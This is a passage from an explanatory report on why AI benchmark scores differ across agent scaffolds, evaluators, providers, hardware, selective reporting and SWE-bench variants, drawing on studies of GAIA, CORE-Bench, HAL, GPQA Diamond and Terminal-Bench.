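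Starace offers two explanations that the data can't distinguish. A poor scaffold may waste more of a capable model's ability when the task is hard, or strong models may have had little room to improve on the easy questions. The contrast remains after converting the scores to logits, with Opus's gap at about 0.2 logits at Level 1 and 1.4 at Level 2. That weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out. The best models all scored near 85% at Level 1, and if something like a missing web page makes the remaining questions impossible to answer, converting to logits would not correct for it.

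The prediction's failure also depends heavily on the results for ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, the Level 2 difference followed the predicted order, at 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini, a frontier model, did not fit the pattern, with a difference of 11 points. All five models ran with reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan, so the results may not carry over to normal use.

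CORE-Bench also shows no sign that newer models are less sensitive to the scaffold. Scores spanned 8 points across scaffolds for Opus 4.5, 18 for its successor Opus 4.6, and 44 for GPT-5.4. However, single runs on 39 tasks are weak evidence about a trend across models, and three models are too few to establish one. There is little support for assuming that newer models depend less on their scaffolds, and it is unknown whether that assumption would bias a capability trend upward or downward.

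### How a scaffold changes the work

Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs of 390 attempts, using a language model to classify what each agent had done. The same model often solved the same task in a different way when the scaffold changed. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of the paper's unmodified code and 3% from an image of a figure. In CORE-Agent, those shares were 21% and 31%. The shift toward reading images was larger for the other two models. Opus 4.5 took 3% of its answers from images in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 took 1% in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent.

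Agents that read an answer from a figure were right 93% of the time if the code had run properly, but only about half the time if they had given up on the original code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to attempts where it gave up on the code and read a figure instead.

On one task, broken data links in the CORE-Agent scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score but not Opus 4.6's. The task required an agent to recompute an accuracy measure from a paper's data, but the links pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty, searched the web for the published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. Opus 4.6 also had bad links, but it deleted them, created correct ones and solved the task.

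In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran into a different problem on that task, a crash caused by a file path that was too long. It diagnosed the crash, changed one parameter and finished the task. Opus 4.6 made the same fix in Claude Code and computed the correct answer, but it reached the 45-minute limit before the system collected the answer. This failure depended on the time budget as well as the scaffold.

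The way agents repaired broken code mattered too. Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly succeeded in 95% of 269 cases, while agents that rewrote the code from scratch succeeded in 68% of 59. A tendency to rewrite code on harder tasks probably explains little of this difference, because on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, the success rates were almost the same as in the full set, at 96% and 68%. Codex CLI agents used direct fixes 82% of the time, while CORE-Agent used them 49%.

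Agents with equal scores can have different abilities. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of OpenCode and CORE-Agent, yet the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold, and only one of those tasks was the same. If the failures were unrelated, the two sets would share about 1.3 tasks on average, so failure in one scaffold was almost no help in predicting failure in the other. Some of the difference is ordinary run-to-run variation, because each combination of model and scaffold ran only once.

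On GAIA, the planning scaffolds also changed how many tool calls the agents made. At Level 2, agents averaged 22 tool calls per question with ReAct, 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with planner-then-executor. After a tool error, they still reached a correct answer 38%, 57% and 51% of the time, respectively. ReAct agents made the most calls but recovered from errors least often, so a scaffold's effect does not depend only on how much computing it uses.

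A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model doesn't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues found this in their benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent must download records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scaffold handled the failed requests, the duplicates and the submission. On one type of task with five random variations, seven models submitted identical data and all scored perfectly against the true records. When Zhang and colleagues left these steps to the models, four kept a perfect score, GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

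The zeros partly reflect the clerical work of writing out every record, which the models now had to do themselves. Llama could fetch most of the rows but not submit them. Still, a capability trend measured with the original scaffold would have stayed flat at 100% however much the models improved.

### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a Princeton University group, offers broader but patchier evidence. It reports accuracy and cost on nine agent benchmarks and usually tests a model with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models from four developers.

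One team plotted the logit of each score against its cost, with a separate frontier for each scaffold. In the strongest cases, which were on CORE-Bench Hard, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one at about a hundredth of the cost. The team had earlier estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so in these cases changing the scaffold could lower the cost by about as much as two years of progress in models would.

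That comparison is an upper extreme. Each frontier shows the lowest cost of reaching a given accuracy with one scaffold, and the model that achieves it may differ between frontiers. Cost also depends on billing. Nadgir and colleagues noticed that CORE-Agent did not use input caching, which reduces what the provider charges for repeated text. Some other specialist scaffolds in HAL improved accuracy only by using many more tokens.

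The team then asked whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. Their starting regression was:

logit(score) = constant + b × log(cost) + benchmark effect

Cost and benchmark explained about half the variance, with an adjusted R² of 0.519, which includes a penalty for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added a separate effect for each model, and afterward replaced these with one for each scaffold. The scaffold effects improved the fit more, and they conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variance in these data than models do.

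This result is weaker evidence about capability trends than it seems, because it concerns performance at a given price. The regression includes cost, and more expensive models tend to be more capable, so the cost term absorbs part of the difference between models that would otherwise appear in the model effects.

The regression can also fit scaffold effects more flexibly than model effects. Eleven of HAL's 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so each of their effects can be fitted to that benchmark's results alone, while each model has a single effect across all the benchmarks it appears on. If a model is good at science code and poor at web browsing, the regression treats the difference as unexplained variation. The team also acknowledges that specialist scaffolds may be so closely tailored to their benchmarks that their advantage would disappear on similar tasks elsewhere.

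Models also explain a larger share of the variance when they differ more in ability. Eighteen frontier models differ less than the models in a trend that spans many years. In the τ-bench experiment, scaffolds accounted for 2.9% of the variance and models for 0.8%, but the three models were close in ability and nearly all the variance came from other sources.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 task attempts by 54 models from the same leaderboard, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. They used a method suited to missing combinations to split the logit of an agent's chance of solving a task into contributions from the benchmark, the task, the model, the scaffold and the combinations of these, and estimated the typical size of each contribution. The table lists the contributions that involve models or scaffolds.

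| Source of variation | Standard deviation (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Model, specific to a benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12–0.80 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06–1.74 |
| Scaffold, specific to a benchmark | 0.69 | 0.06–1.43 |
| Model–scaffold pair | 0.36 | 0.05–0.61 |
| Model–scaffold pair, specific to a benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24–0.79 |
| Model, specific to a task | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
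| Scaffold, specific to a task | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |

The probability that general differences between scaffolds are larger than those between models is about 50%. The interval for scaffolds runs from almost zero to twice the estimate for models, because so few scaffolds appear on more than one benchmark. One general scaffold, present on eight of the nine benchmarks, provides most of the links between them. Gundlach and colleagues' ranking of scaffolds above models is therefore uncertain even for this leaderboard.

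The evidence is stronger for individual tasks. There is an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold has a larger effect than the choice of model on which tasks get solved. This agrees with the CORE-Bench logs, where two scaffolds with equal scores failed on different tasks.

These standard deviations describe the chance of solving a given task. They would be smaller for a benchmark's overall score, because a helpful scaffold makes little difference on tasks the agent is already almost certain to solve or fail. When task difficulty varies as much as it does in HAL, a shift of one logit on every task moves the logit of the overall score by only about half as much.

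None of these studies can show how much scaffolds have distorted a capability trend. The distortion depends on how the scaffold offset changes with release date, and Gundlach and colleagues state that HAL lacks the longitudinal data to show whether scaffolds have improved.

### Uniform gains and model-specific gains

On ScienceAgentBench, a HAL benchmark of data-driven research tasks, the specialist scaffold made every model tested with it more accurate and cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues call this a "rising-tide" change. On GAIA, switching from HAL's generalist scaffold to a specialist research agent improved some models and made others worse, which they call a "turbulent" change. They counted about as many turbulent changes as rising-tide changes across the leaderboard.

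Changing the scaffold can reorder the models. On HAL's version of GAIA, the rank correlation between the two scaffolds (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was only 0.17. This means that two randomly chosen models keep their order about 58% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order was largely the same across scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues measure this stability with what they call inter-scaffold reliability, which is roughly the expected correlation, on the logit scale, between models' results in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals are wide (0.00 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard) because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

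CORE-Bench Hard has a high value, 0.85, even though Gundlach and colleagues found that the order of models on it partly reversed between CORE-Agent and Claude Code. The two results probably describe different groups of models. The Claude Code runs used a few Claude models of similar strength, so small differences can reverse their order. The 0.85 estimate draws on 34 models with a much wider range of scores. A scaffold change may preserve the broad order but change the order of the top models, which are the ones a frontier trend follows.

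More tasks do little to solve this problem. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

M / (M + P/k)

where M is the variance between models, P is the variance of the model–scaffold pairs, and k is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks has dropped out of the formula. On Online-Mind2Web, an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153, and on no HAL benchmark would the improvement exceed about 0.10. Testing each model in more scaffolds would help, because k divides the variance that comes from the pairs.

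The same pair effects limit what a bridge run can correct. Suppose an evaluator replaces an old scaffold with a new one and runs model A in both. The difference between A's two scores, in logits, is:

(new scaffold − old scaffold) + (A's fit with new − A's fit with old)

The first bracket is the part of the change that is the same for every model, and the second is the change in how well the scaffold fits model A. If the evaluator subtracts the whole difference from model B's score, this removes the shared part, but it also subtracts A's change in fit and leaves B's in place. The correction is exact only if A and B respond to the new scaffold in the same way.

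Starace's two planning scaffolds show how wrong an estimate can be when one model is used as the bridge between scaffolds. On Level 2, excluding the spoiled attempts, moving from planner-then-executor to Planner-Actor-Rater raises Haiku's score by 1.15 logits, Sonnet's by 0.17 and Opus's by 0.09, but lowers GPT-5.5's by 0.27 and Gemini's by 0.71. An evaluator who used Haiku as the bridge would conclude that the new scaffold adds 1.15 logits and subtract this from Gemini's new score of 75%. That would give an estimate of 49% for Gemini in the old scaffold, where it actually scored 86%.

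Subtracting the average gain of all four other models gives 69%, which is still 17 points too low. Sampling error accounts for some of the variation between models, but the offsets of Haiku and Gemini differ by 1.9 logits, more than five times the standard error implied by Starace's intervals.

Using one scaffold for every model removes the need for a correction, but the measured gap between models still depends on which scaffold is used. Gemini is ahead of Haiku by 1.1 logits with Planner-Actor-Rater and by 2.9 with planner-then-executor. If these were the first and last models in a series, two evaluators who each used a different one of these scaffolds throughout would report rates of progress that differed by a factor of 2.7.

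Pair effects may partly cancel out across many models if they are unrelated to release date. On any one HAL benchmark, the general and benchmark-specific pair effects together have a standard deviation of about 0.66 logits, compared with about 0.94 for differences between models. The 0.66 figure is larger than Bulut's estimates of 0.31 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because HAL compares scaffolds that differ more in design.

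Scaffold effects would not cancel out if models and scaffolds became better matched over time. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, so that each new pair fits better than the last. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 did far better in Codex CLI than in other scaffolds, which is consistent with this idea, but Opus 4.6 did at least as well in CORE-Agent as in Claude Code. If the idea is right, scores would rise faster in a series that tests each model in its developer's latest scaffold than in one that uses a fixed scaffold. The extra gain would be real for people who use the matched products, but it would not transfer to the same models in other software.

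## Do scores agree when someone else runs the same benchmark?

A test that needs no scaffold should be easier to reproduce than an agent benchmark. GPQA Diamond needs none, because the model answers its 198 science questions without tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% of the questions right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access.

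Evaluators usually rebuild a benchmark inside their own harness and rarely run the code its creators published. The table gives the settings of the four public libraries that Epoch AI compared.

| Library | What the prompt asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking, no set answer format | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, with the answer letter on the last line | 0.5 |
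| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The answer letter, with no mention of steps | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | The answer letter on the last line, with no mention of steps | 0.5 |

A single library can also use different prompts for different models. Simple-evals adds a one-line system message (a standing instruction that precedes the question) for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none for reasoning models. Even if every score in a series came from this library, the prompt would therefore change at the point where reasoning models begin.

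Differences in prompt and temperature may matter little. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across prompts and temperatures, and that range is within sampling error. The standard error of a success rate p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 3.0 percentage points for p = 0.77 and n = 198. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.2 points. A six-point gap is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time. The gap between the best and worst of several settings is larger on average than the gap between two, at about six points for four equally good settings.

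This formula overstates the noise because it treats every run as a fresh sample of questions. All the runs used the same 198 questions, so luck in choosing them affects every setting alike and can't explain differences between settings. As a more direct check, Epoch AI repeated the test with the same implementation, and its scores varied about as much as they had between settings. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the prompt or temperature mattered, though it is too small to rule out an effect of two or three points.

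### Developers' scores and independent scores

The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65% in Anthropic's run and 55% in Epoch AI's, is harder to attribute to chance. Epoch AI's standard error is 3 points, but most of that comes from the choice of questions, which was the same in both runs. Epoch AI believes the settings differed but could not determine how, because published benchmark results often leave out the prompt and temperature.

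In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
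| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. Of the seven scores from developers, six are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap is only 1.1 points. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by taking majority votes over many samples.

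The test is not very sensitive, because with these standard errors a published score would have to differ from the independent one by four to six points to count as significant. The standard errors again include variation from the choice of questions, which cancels when both runs use the same ones. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. Even so, an average gap of about one point makes large, systematic inflation unlikely on this benchmark.

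The two findings are compatible if settings used to matter more. Epoch AI says that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one, but that this was not always the case. A chart that mixes sources is therefore most likely to be distorted at its early end. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, Epoch AI's scores rise by 0.80 logits and Anthropic's by 0.47. Taking the first score from Anthropic and the second from Epoch AI would give a rise of 0.39, and the reverse would give 0.89.

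GPQA Diamond has since become much less useful for measuring frontier models. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent set of results, has leading scores near 95%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because it is saturated. Small disagreements between evaluators also matter more near the ceiling. Scores of 95% and 97% are 0.53 logits apart, about five times the gap between 74% and 76%.

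### The route to the model

An outside evaluator often reaches an open model, one with downloadable weights, through a company that runs it on rented servers. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs each and everything else unchanged. The scores depended on the provider for every model, although the size of the effect varied. The causes were mostly technical faults:

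- Some providers refused requests because the evaluator had sent too many, especially for the model GLM-4.6.
- Some returned empty answers, or answers that stopped before the token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test, and several providers did not allow that many.
- One provider never received the setting for reasoning effort from the intermediary service, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

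In this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. For the scores on its public benchmarking site, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. Evaluators who leave errors in can flatten a trend. If a share f of requests fails at random, a model with a true success rate of p scores p(1 − f). With f at 5%, a true rate of 50% becomes 47.5%, a loss of 0.10 logits, while a true rate of 95% becomes 90.25%, a loss of 0.72. The same failure rate lowers the better model's score more, and no model can score above 95%. Truncated answers probably lower scores less than random failures do, because long answers tend to come from hard questions that the model might have got wrong anyway.

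Providers were also noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often have bugs that providers later fix, while independent evaluators want to publish results immediately. If evaluators later correct the scores of older models but not those of the newest ones, progress seems to slow at the end of the chart. If nobody repeated the tests and every model had similar problems at launch, all the scores would be lowered by similar amounts and the slope would change little.

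The programming interface can affect scores more than the provider does. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, when the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn, and 64 when it did not. MiniMax traced the problem to a widely used interface, OpenAI's Chat Completions, which has no way to send the reasoning back. Many applications also left the reasoning out when they used Anthropic's interface, which does support returning it.

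| MiniMax-M2 | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 1.33 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 0.54 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 0.39 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 0.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 0.10 |

The offset on τ²-bench is about 13 times the offset on SWE-bench Verified, so an evaluator could not measure an interface's effect on one benchmark and use it to correct scores on another. MiniMax gave no error bars, and the same post encourages customers to use MiniMax's own service. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a test the model answers in a single turn, like GPQA Diamond, would not have this problem.

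Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, received similar complaints. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a large share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. The company set fixed values for those settings in its own interface. It then found a large gap between a third-party service's score and its own on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Moonshot AI now publishes checks for providers. One is a mathematics test with very long answers, because short tests can miss the damage from compressing a model's weights or from faults in its working memory.

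### Hardware and resource limits

Even the same weights, prompt and software can give different answers on different processors. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). They set the temperature to zero, so the models always chose the most probable next token, which should make their output repeatable.

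The same model can give different answers under different configurations because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the configuration affects the order. In one case, the two leading candidates for the next word had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, so close that a rounding error could switch them. Once one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too, and reasoning models write long answers with many such near-ties.

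With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition test, and 1.0 point on MATH500. The difference is mostly due to test size, since AIME 2024 has 30 questions and MATH500 has 500. With a more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME 2024 and 0.1 points on MATH500. Yuan and colleagues recommend many runs with random sampling, or the 32-bit format if an evaluator can do only one run at zero temperature.

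Rounding differences act mainly as noise, so averaging repeated runs removes most of their effect. Limits on the computing resources available to an agent can shift scores consistently, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing for technical reasons. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down the moment it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed it to exceed the amount briefly.

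Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the experiment that followed. The company ran the same Claude model with the same agent software and tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap (p < 0.01), and technical failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

The gain came partly from fewer crashes and partly from agents being able to install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut technical failures to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut these failures by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, so the extra resources must have done more than prevent crashes. On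 one task that involved fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a full set of data science tools, which exhausted the memory under a strict limit. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and did not need the extra memory.

A moderate allowance therefore makes the test more reliable, while an unlimited one makes it easier, especially for models that use a lot of resources. In a second experiment, Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The company advises scepticism about leads of less than three points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It found effects in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other developers' models.

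### What a large audit found

Checks like these are possible only if at least two parties have tested the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

When only one organization reports a score, it is usually not the model's developer. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Much of the collection comes from public leaderboards, which test many models that nobody else does. More organizations test prominent models. GPT-5 has results from 19 organizations, and 41% of the models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro have results from two or more. The 98.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how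 many frontier models have had a second test, but it does mean analysts can't check most scores in the public record against another source.

For the pairs with more than one reporter, Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%, which appear to conflict. They count a disagreement when scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. The two rates have different denominators:

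- The 7.2% is a share of all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters. These make up 1.8% of 49,865, or about 900 pairs, so roughly 65 pairs contain a disagreement.
- The 51.9% is a share of 181 metric groups. In a metric group, more than one organization has scored the same model on the same part of a benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differ by more than the threshold.

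There are only 181 groups, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs contain none, presumably because the reporters used different subsets or metrics. These pairs can't count as disagreements no matter how far apart the reported scores are, but they are still included in the denominator of the 7.2%. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores differ by more than five points, although it comes from a small and unrepresentative part of the record.

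The five-point threshold doesn't adjust for sampling noise, so these gaps don't show that half of all comparable scores are wrong, or even that the settings differed. Suppose two evaluators each run a model once with identical settings, and it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Their scores would differ by more than five points about 63% of the time on a 30-question test, about 23% of the time on 198 questions, and less than 1% of the time on 1,000 questions. Chance gaps this large are less common on real tests, because models answer many questions the same way every time and evaluators often average several runs. The threshold can also miss real differences near the ceiling. Scores of 90% and 94% count as agreement, although they are 0.55 logits apart.

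Some disagreements may come from errors in matching names. The audit uses software to match different names for the same model, metric or benchmark. In a check of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two different tests creates a false disagreement, and splitting one test in two hides that several sources reported scores on it. One of the largest gaps is for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, with 20.9% from one organization and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so these may be scores for two different models.

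Three organizations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Sampling error on a 500-question test can't explain a 14-point spread, so the settings, the scoring or the records must differ.

### Scores that nobody published

A series built from published scores also depends on which results developers choose to release. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of a single model. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics test and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. AIME 2025 was the most common, but it appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

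These figures cover announcements, not the longer technical documents where developers may publish more scores. But they also make the announcements look more comparable than they are, because Baack and colleagues usually counted variants of a metric as the same benchmark. Two announcements that share a benchmark name may have used different settings.

If developers tend to leave out results that make a model look weak, the published scores are higher on average than the full set would be. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and the developer publishes the best five. Their average will be about 0.37 logits too high. If the developer of a later model publishes the best five of 20, their average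 will be about 0.61 logits too high. A trend line through the two models would include about 0.24 logits of progress that came only from choosing among more benchmarks.

The effect also depends on the kind of trend. When weak models are missing from a single benchmark, the average published score rises, but a frontier trend changes little because developers have a strong incentive to publish record scores. Choosing which settings to report distorts the frontier trend more, because it can raise the record score.

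Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that it let a few developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the leaderboard's scale. An experiment on the real leaderboard confirmed that multiple entries can give an advantage even when the models are identical.

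Developers can select favorable results without intending to mislead anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as search, using many plausible prompts for each model. Most published scores were above the median of the results. A developer who tries several prompts during development and reports the score from the one that worked best would produce this pattern.

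Analysts can leave out heavily tuned results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* favoured models that were not heavily optimised for one benchmark and excluded the many specialised agent scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified. Such entries could have made a model's estimated capability unrepresentative.

Developers also choose whether to rerun competing models or copy their scores from other reports. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used two language models to examine 40 technical reports on open-weight models and checked the quotations they returned against the text. Developers reran the competing models under one setup in only eight of the reports. A table with copied scores can place results from different setups side by side. Anyone who collects scores from many reports could also mistake a copied score for an independent confirmation of the original.

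### Innocent reasons for a gap

A developer's score can be higher than an independent one even without selective reporting. The developer knows which temperature, token limit and interface suit the model, while an outsider may have to find them by trial and error. The experience of MiniMax and Moonshot AI shows how easily an outsider can get too low a score by accident. Anthropic says that a developer can also reserve hardware for its tests, while outside evaluators share a public service whose speed varies during the day. Anthropic has seen success rates change with the time of day but has not formally measured the effect. Developers and outside evaluators have disagreed over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where differences in budget and test version also matter.

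Missing scores can also have harmless explanations. A developer may drop a saturated benchmark, or skip an image-understanding test for a text-only model. Baack and colleagues found that during 2025, announcements featured mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and agent tasks more often. This shift could reflect what customers want to know, but it still leaves the older series with fewer new data points.

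Two matching scores also don't always confirm each other independently. According to Epoch AI, evaluators of open models often have to experiment with third-party services when trying to replicate a known score. This is a sensible way to find faults, but an evaluator who adjusts the setup until the result matches the developer's score will correct errors that make their own score too low and may never notice one that makes the developer's too high.

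Rerunning the model with the developer's exact settings would help separate these explanations. If the independent score then rises to the published one, the settings caused the gap; if not, luck, selection or an error becomes more likely. Public records seldom include the settings needed for this test. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party, and looked for the temperature and token limit behind each score. The outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of this information on average, and the developers' entries contained none. Some of the missing information may be in documents that the audit's software did not capture.

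## Which SWE-bench scores belong on one line?

SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can repair real software. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that programmers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and it edits the files. The evaluator then runs two groups of tests that the agent can't see. One group failed before the programmers' repair and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent has solved the problem. The other group passed both times, so it checks whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

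Several benchmarks share this design and most of the name.

| Variant | Tasks | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (original) | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects |
| Lite | 300 | A cheaper and easier subset of the original |
| Verified | 500 | A subset of the original that human reviewers judged fair |
| Bash Only | 500 | The Verified tasks, with every model in one simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent |
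| Multilingual | 300 | 42 projects in nine programming languages |
| Multimodal | 480 | Issues that include images |
| Pro, public set | 731 | Larger repairs, from 11 projects in four languages |
| Pro, commercial set | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups |
| Pro, held-out set | 858 | 12 other projects, kept private as a check on the public set |

The SWE-bench team lists the first six on its website, but Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reference solutions in Pro change 107 lines across four files on average, while 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

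OpenAI created Verified with the SWE-bench team because many of the original tasks were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified with the best open-source scaffold, a rise of 0.96 logits with no change in the model. Verified has a somewhat easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers removed impossible ones.

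The variant affects the slope as well as the level. A set of notes on Anthropic's results, *SWE-bench*, gives scores for the same two models on four variants:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.30 |
| Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.12 |
| Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 0.67 |
| Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 1.35 |

The gain between these models is about twice as large on Verified as on Multilingual. It is almost twice as large on Pro as on Verified in percentage points, but smaller in logits.

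Similar names make the variants easy to confuse. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), a post on the Bash Only results, described the test set as the 2,294 original tasks instead of the 500 in Verified. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses another subset, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% at high reasoning effort. The same model scored 70% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers all 500 tasks. The scaffolds may also have differed, so the tasks may not explain the whole 30-point gap.

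### Tasks missing from Verified

Scores labeled "SWE-bench Verified" don't always cover all 500 tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 484. The reasons are usually technical. For example, some tests need network access or software versions that conflict with each other, so a correct repair can fail on the evaluator's machines.

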